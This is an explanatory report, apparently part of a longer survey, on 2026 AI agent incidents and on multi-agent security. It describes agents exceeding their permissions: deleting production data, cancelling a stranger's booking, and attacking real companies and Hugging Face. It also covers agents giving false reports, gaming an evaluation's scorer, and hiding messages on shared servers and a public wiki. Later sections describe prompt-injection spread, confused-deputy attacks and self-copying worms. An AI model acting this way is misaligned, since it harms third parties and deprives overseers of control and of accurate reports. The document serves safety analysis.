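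The user had stated the freeze clearly, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had the access needed to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he said "should never be possible".

The false reports made things worse. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier data would not work, but he recovered it manually. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and it is unclear from the record which is true. Either way, a user who believed the answer might have given up on the data. According to NDTV, Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Repeated fabrication that hides failure is stronger evidence of deception than one wrong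 answer about a technical feature, but it could also come from a model producing whatever makes the work look finished.

The agent's own explanation does not help much either. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, it reportedly replied that it had "panicked". A language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked for one, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether it describes what led to the deletion. Before the deletion came to light, Lemkin had asked the agent to write an apology for its earlier misbehaviour, and he thought that this too contained lies or half-truths.

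Replit automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, none of which requires knowing what the agent intended.

### The gym booking in Australia

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man named Andrew whose OpenClaw agent managed his gym bookings. He had first asked it to book a session during a busy period, according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026). Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit.

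Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The test removed a stranger from the list and moved Andrew up to third, and the agent could not put the stranger back.

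Andrew set no limits on his goal, though most people would assume that getting a better place doesn't include removing someone else. The waiting list was the obstacle, and the booking system let every user cancel other people's places. Andrew could not have authorised the cancellation, because the place belonged to someone else and the gym ran the list. Ordering it would have been misuse of the agent, but he had not ordered it, so the agent was rogue, at least towards the gym and its customer.

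The message is fairly good evidence that the agent cancelled another person's reservation deliberately. The agent identified the missing check, chose whose reservation to cancel and recognised that the cancellation had worked. The message is weaker evidence that the agent understood the act as harmful, since it described the cancellation as a test and reported it openly, although a safe test would have used one of Andrew's own reservations.

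ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, called this specification gaming, where an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets its objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. It advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to approve actions that affect other users. ASD relied on ABC's report, so its advice doesn't independently confirm the story. Some online commenters doubt that it happened as described.

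### Three outside organisations

The most thoroughly examined cases come from tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its own models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

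Each model was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The instructions set no limits on where to look, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse.

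In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's systems. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year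 as 2026.

In the third exercise, when an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic initially judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. By its account, the models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise.

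### What further tests revealed about the models

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

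The researchers restarted the models at different points in the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of them.

| Model | Anthropic's account in July | Findings in September |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Continued after recognising that its target was real | Had assumed, without checking, that the real company was part of the exercise. Attacked significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |
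| Mythos 5 | Mistook the internet for a simulation | Continued when the evidence against a simulation became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous |
| Unreleased research model | Stopped when it realised its target was real | Continued in most of the repeated runs, so the original stop may have been luck |

Opus 4.7's response to new clues suggests that a mistake about its authority caused much of the harm. Clear limits are therefore valuable, and Anthropic now recommends stating them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the model discovers that it has access, whereas a false description leaves it with no rule to follow.

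Mythos 5 is more worrying. When researchers showed separate copies of it the same results without the rest of the run, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. During the run, the model seems to have interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The legal concept of recklessness, which lies between intent and accident, fits reasonably well here. Mythos 5 risked harming strangers, but its false belief still mattered somewhat, because it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

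Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. These findings are evidence against the models having pursued plans of their own. But the false statement about internet access can't explain every such case. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

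In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. These models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

The link to reward hacking remains uncertain. In August Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to the incidents. In September it reported no single root cause for the biased reasoning, which had not become more common during reinforcement learning. Recklessness may have a different cause, and the experiment with 80 faulty environments is more relevant to that question.

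### Could agents start a deployment of their own?

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

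The agents' skill with software gave them the means to start a rogue deployment. Where progress was easy to check, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which matter more for keeping a deployment hidden than for starting it.

METR's evidence of motive came largely from agents under pressure to finish a task. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases of agents clearly acting against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR drew 18 cases from its own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that reported them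 anonymously. It excluded tests designed to provoke misconduct, so the objection to the blackmail experiments doesn't apply here.

The catalogue can't show which company's agents misbehave most. Anthropic's published safety documents supplied 21 of the cases, but this may be because Anthropic publishes more. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7, which was involved in seven of the incidents, to help grade severity. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases.

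Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, went further than METR's evidence when he summarised the report as finding that models had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals". An agent might start an unauthorised deployment to get more computing power for an assigned task, which would still be dangerous but would not show that the agent had a lasting goal of its own.

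Opportunity depended on how well the companies watched their agents. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. The models of early 2026 needed to write out their reasoning to do difficult work, so they would have had trouble planning such an attack in secret. None of the agents in the 44 incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs.

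METR therefore judged that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Both limits apply only once someone at the company has noticed a problem and started looking. The assessment covers the models of early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

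## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two months after METR published its assessment, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and were looking for something at Hugging Face that would help them cheat.

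Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report by OpenAI and an investigation by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, both dated 26 August. The investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined what the agents wrote to one another and in their reasoning.

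### From a note in May to an outage in July

OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages. Many agents shared one copy of Artifactory and one set of credentials.

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a file of protein data and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. The shared credentials let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

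By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information on the board. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time, but OpenAI does not describe any response. On 26 May, agents in another experiment found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and used them to create pages on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, which came six weeks later.

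On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July.

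On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control of Artifactory. They took it offline, removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI started a clean copy on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the outage investigation, so this was partly a failure to pass on information.

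### The intrusion of 8–13 July

Shortly after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again through Artifactory. Later that day they set up new message boards there, this time writing messages in folder names.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next morning it uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal information, including working credentials. Other agents copied the method. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single server process to having administrator rights in several clusters, the groups of computers that run the company's services.

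By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some private data and credentials for internal systems, including the company's messaging platform. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the code, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

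The agents also used computers and accounts belonging to others. They took over a testing program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal says its own platform remained secure. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public statement that agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

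Much of the activity ended before Hugging Face shut the agents out. Many agents on the board stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, and all 11 of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, so the speed of its defence only partly explains why the intrusion went no further.

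### How OpenAI discovered its own role

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had detected it with the help of AI but did not know which model the attacker had used. When its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse the record of more than 17,000 events, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

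On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Agents there had gained control of one of the company's clusters. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and had used keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

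On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of the credentials in its response to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own records. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

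In that first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to its technical report, the alert of 19 July came six days after the intrusion had ended and concerned OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI did not connect the alert to the intrusion until 20 July. The first statement also called the testing environment "highly isolated", although agents had been reaching the internet from OpenAI's research systems since May. OpenAI published the fuller history itself five weeks later.

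### How the agents found one another

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 of them had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

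In each ExploitGym task, an agent must capture a flag by using a particular flaw to break into a program. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal anything. While looking for another way, it saw traces in Artifactory of other agents installing software and found that it could create folders there. On the evening of 8 July, it used a folder name to ask for ideas.

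Other agents found the folder because they were searching Artifactory for much the same reason. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's version did not check how a flag was obtained, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. They spent the following days trying to get around this expected check, and broke into another company as part of that effort.

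### How they divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute allowance. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to the new agent.

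Some agents tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one, and others tried to find out how the scorer worked. Many also looked for ways to make their records look legitimate to the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were rarely trying to deceive humans.

The agents developed rules for working together. One agent might be the "owner" of a shared resource, and others could ask it to hold off or veto its plans. In one case, an agent that had gained access to someone's email credentials proposed writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent complied. The rules did not always work this well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied.

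Agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. Some looked for agents that had little computing allowance left and pressed them to take part. In one experiment, an agent would try to crash the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the original did not come back, the agent would almost certainly fail.

Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved some things a single agent could not have, even with much more time. By 13 July, however, its members still had no general method they trusted to get past the scorer.

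### Why agents joined the attack

The attack grew quickly on 11 July, after a second agent confirmed that the malicious dataset worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part, some perhaps only briefly. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

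| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

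Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had mistaken Hugging Face for a permitted target, as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had done with a real company. One OpenAI agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others treated the message board as the proper authority.

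These agents were rogue by any reasonable definition. OpenAI had instructed each one to use a specific flaw against a specific program, but no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and Hugging Face had not authorised anything. About a quarter of the agents in the table cited an assignment or a division of labour, but the agents that assigned the work had no authority to do so.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

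OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Its best evidence concerns the tasks. ExploitGym has 898 of them, and no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

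(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that agents went to the board because their tasks were hard. It is weaker evidence that the tasks were impossible, since some may only have been too difficult for the models so far. However, ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. If this is right, models must have passed some impossible tasks by other means, and OpenAI's scoring would not have detected it.

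OpenAI also found that agents with a higher reasoning effort, which lets them write more reasoning before they finish, were more likely to join the board. OpenAI set the effort levels itself, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than to a simple correlation. Long runs may make a model more prone to break rules, or they may just give it more time to find the board. OpenAI's figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

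Neither explanation accounts for why the agents attacked other systems when they reached a dead end. OpenAI points to training as the reason. In one task, an agent had to change the update time shown on a social media post but had no proper way to do so. It gave itself administrator rights on its machine and changed the time, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, became much more common.

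The research model had also trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were available, so it may have learned directly that Artifactory was useful for both. Training had reinforced this reward hacking. By failing to stop it in May, OpenAI may have made the July intrusion more likely. Outside investigators have not checked this part of the explanation because their review did not cover training.

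Instructions also seem to have mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. This reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The result is reassuring about the products, but it also means that good behaviour depended heavily on safeguards that OpenAI had left out of its tests.

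### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Its August report gives essentially the same motive, that agents wanted solutions to copy instead of doing the task.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They had the flags but no way to make the scorer accept them, and they hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs would help. In the sample of 100, about 60 agents mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

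The second account fits the agents' situation better, but the evidence for it is inconclusive. The two motives overlap, because an agent might want the same record either to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had judged it. Wijk and colleagues also did not have time to check the model's classifications carefully. Many agents had no clear plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old logs might contain something new and could help the others.

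The disagreement affects what would have prevented the attack. Keeping the answers out of reach would have removed the incentive if the agents were trying to get them, but would have made little difference if they were trying to understand the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents honestly report one and still get credit, would have addressed either goal.

### What the outside investigators could see

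Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training incidents in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The company's safeguards and its handling of the incident were also out of scope, so OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June is the only one available.

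OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details about the research model's training. The investigators say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

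During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered around 30% of the relevant activity. They pointed out the gap, and OpenAI invited them back to study about 1,300 transcripts covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The main figures come from this larger set and are probably close to the truth.

The detailed interpretations are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attacking agents, to read them. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. These problems matter most for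 their conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because a model that interprets other agents too charitably would tend to miss such attempts.

### The takeover of DseWiki

In early September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on DseWiki, a public but largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. Fortune (2026) reported that they had used it as a private message board for about two months. Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective discovered the posts. According to the technology site tbreak, the researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits.

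The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, two days before other agents reached the internet through Artifactory. They posted lists of links at first, but in June they began to address one another, pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started making backup copies with names that would come last. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Since the moderator had been deleting the agents' posts for weeks, the claim in The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that nobody noticed until late August can only be true of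 the agents' connection with OpenAI.

DseWiki lets anyone edit its pages, so the agents did not have to break in. The harm was mostly clutter and extra work for the moderator. The agents still exceeded their authority, because OpenAI had not meant them to write on the public internet.

The more serious dispute is about when OpenAI knew. According to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, sources told Reuters the company had known for weeks without making it public. Willison presumes OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, someone at the company had seen agents misusing a public site five days before staff let ExploitGym continue. But the agents may have stopped for another reason, such as the end of a training run, and OpenAI may have made the connection only during its review that summer.

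On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. The wiki posts do not clearly contradict this, since they involved no break-in and were fewer than the messages on the Artifactory board. But OpenAI's technical report, published about a week before the story broke, describes improvised channels between agents without mentioning DseWiki. Several OpenAI researchers had told Wijk and colleagues that the company's models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The wiki therefore looks like part of a pattern OpenAI knew about, whether or not its staff knew about this site.

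The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the EU is investigating and that OpenAI has acknowledged transparency failures. The entry is an AI-generated summary that treats the wiki and Hugging Face cases as one incident, so it is unclear which case the acknowledgement covers. Fortune reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

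Reports in September also described OpenAI's agents accessing Australian government systems. OpenAI gave its assurance on 28 July, before those reports, so it does not establish how serious that access was.

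## How one compromised agent affects the others

In July 2026, OpenAI agents met on a message board, and a way into Hugging Face that one of them found spread to hundreds of others within a day. Nobody had hijacked these agents, but hostile instructions can spread by the same routes. An attacker who controls one office agent may be able to reach others that never read outside email and that have access the first agent lacks.

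### How harm travels between agents

Suppose a company runs three agents. A mail agent reads messages from outside, a records agent opens staff files, and a finance agent prepares payments. A hostile email changes what the mail agent does.

The simplest way for a compromised agent to affect another is to send it a message. For example, the mail agent could tell the finance agent that a supplier has new bank details, and the finance agent would receive this as ordinary text from another agent. Free-text messages between agents are common in experimental systems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that 10 of 15 academic designs for groups of trading agents use them.

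A delegated task carries a goal as well as information, and the agent that receives it often sees only its own part. The mail agent could ask for a list of new employees, then for their bank details, then for a short summary to send out. Each request looks routine. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, cites experiments in which harmless fragments became harmful when combined. Some agents also create helper agents, which can inherit their creator's memory and access rights.

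A compromised agent's influence spreads more slowly through shared memory and files, but it lasts longer. If the mail agent writes the false bank details into a common file, other agents may use them weeks after the mail agent is shut down. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems, whereas traditional security is mostly concerned with who may change a file. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a demonstration called AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through the code repositories they worked on. A market price can also serve as a shared record. In one of the trading designs, the price is that of the last trade, so a single agent's trade changes the price all the others read.

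### The confused deputy

The fourth channel is borrowed permission. The mail agent cannot open staff files, so the attacker has it ask the records agent for an employee's home address, supposedly to correct a delivery. The records agent is allowed to open the file and has instructions to help other company agents, so it sends the address. The mail agent, which is allowed to write to anyone, then forwards the address to the attacker.

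The records agent is a confused deputy, because it used its own access for someone who had none. Nobody hijacked it, and it broke no access rule. If each step were checked only for whether the agent may open the file or send the email, every step would pass. It would be more useful to check whether the person who started the chain had a right to the address. The records agent couldn't do that, because the mail agent's message didn't mention that the request began with a stranger's email.

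Yang and colleagues describe the general failure as losing track of a task's origin, purpose or scope as agents delegate it to one another. In their main example, text from outside passes through several uncompromised agents until it reaches one that can run code or send email. A company can therefore give every agent sensible permissions and still have an unsafe system, because an attacker may be able to use the combined permissions of all the agents that act on one another's requests.

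### Text that copies itself

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. The best known early example, the Morris worm, crossed the internet within hours in 1988. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed that ordinary text can spread between email assistants in a similar way, and called their worm Morris II.

The assistants in the experiment stored incoming emails in a searchable database. When a user wanted to write a message, the assistant looked up related emails and gave them to the model as background. If the hostile email was among them, its instructions led the model to copy the hostile email's full text into the new message, along with private details from the user's other emails. The recipient's assistant then stored that message and could spread the instructions in the same way.

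Cohen and colleagues tested this on the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. They used 100 emails from each person and added the hostile one. When the assistant looked up 20 emails at a time, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts repeated the hostile text and included private data. The main obstacle to the attack seems to have been getting the assistant to look up the hostile email. In one test, the assistant found it between 19.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending only on how the email began.

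The model usually copied the text accurately once it had read it. In simulated chains of 20 assistants, more than 90% of the copies still worked up to the eleventh assistant. By the twentieth, between 40% and 80% still worked, depending on how many other emails the model was reading.

Morris II had no way to select its recipients or send information back to its author. It leaked each user's information to whomever that user wrote to next. The researchers tested it only in a laboratory, against an assistant they had built. Nobody has observed it spreading on public email systems, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* rightly treats the work as proof only that such a worm is feasible.

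In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied self-copying text within a single group of agents. To steal data, their attack had to take over at least three agents: one that read a hostile document, one that could open a database and one that could write code to send the data out. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an injection that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying text spread further, but it succeeded about 20% less often than when all the agents shared the full conversation.

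Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, one of them infected at the start. The text reached every agent in a town of 10 after an average of 4.7 rounds of conversation and every agent in a town of 50 after about 11. A town five times as large took little more than twice as long because each newly infected agent infected others in turn. The spread slowed only when few uninfected agents remained.

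The spread of the hostile text depended on the agents' memory. Before speaking, each agent recalled three memories, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. The hostile text included an instruction to give it the highest rating, and the model did so. Without that instruction, GPT-4o rated the text 1.94 out of 10 on average, agents recalled other memories instead, and the infection died out after about three rounds. Self-copying text spreads only if agents keep recalling it long enough to pass it on, so forgetting can work as a defence.

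The attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the older, weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring the hostile text, but when it did obey, it followed the instructions more accurately. This is a reason to test models' resistance to attack and competence together, though both models are too out of date for the result to be a guide to current products.

Later studies tested attacks in more realistic settings. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrated a self-copying attack on OpenClaw that spread through several agents in turn and persisted between sessions. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes for prompt injection in a six-agent system modelled on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's design cut this rate to 4.2%.

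It is harder to tell how much of the danger comes from the group itself. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that measure the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the attack could also have been tested on a single agent, but only six compared the two results. The other 15 show that an attack works in a group, but it might have worked just as well on one agent.

### Do agents obey one another more readily than people?

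In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get agents built on 18 models to install a malicious program. They compared what happened when the request came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document, and from another agent that had read such a document.

Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) followed the user's instructions, 15 (83.3%) followed the document's and all 18 followed the other agent's. The three models that refused the document's instructions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried them out when the other agent passed them on. That agent only had to state the command, without trickery or urgent wording. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

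These percentages are the share of models that complied at least once when the researchers tried six wordings up to three times each. A model that complied only 5% of the time would still have a 60% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 independent attempts. The result does not depend only on this generous count, though, since a single wording worked on all 18 models when it came through another agent, and the most effective wording in a document worked on 14 models.

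A bigger problem is that the experiment changed more than who sent the request. The second agent's only job was to execute whatever the first one sent and return the result, so a model that obeyed was also following its operator's instructions. The experiment shows that splitting a system into an agent that reads and an agent that executes can remove the refusal that would have protected a single agent. It is weaker evidence that models trust other AI systems simply because they are AI systems.

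A further test with three of the models supports this reading. The researchers replaced the second agent's general access to the computer with a tool that could only test a network connection. The attack through another agent then failed every time, because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. When the second agent instead had a file-search tool that could also run other programs, the attack worked again on all three models. The second agent's tools mattered at least as much as the source of the request. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and many newer ones resist injected instructions far better.

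### How the arrangement of a group changes the damage

Agents can work in a chain, where each passes its result to the next; in a flat group, where all talk to one another; or in a hierarchy, where some direct or judge the others. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each of six existing systems produce subtle mistakes and measured the effect on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation.

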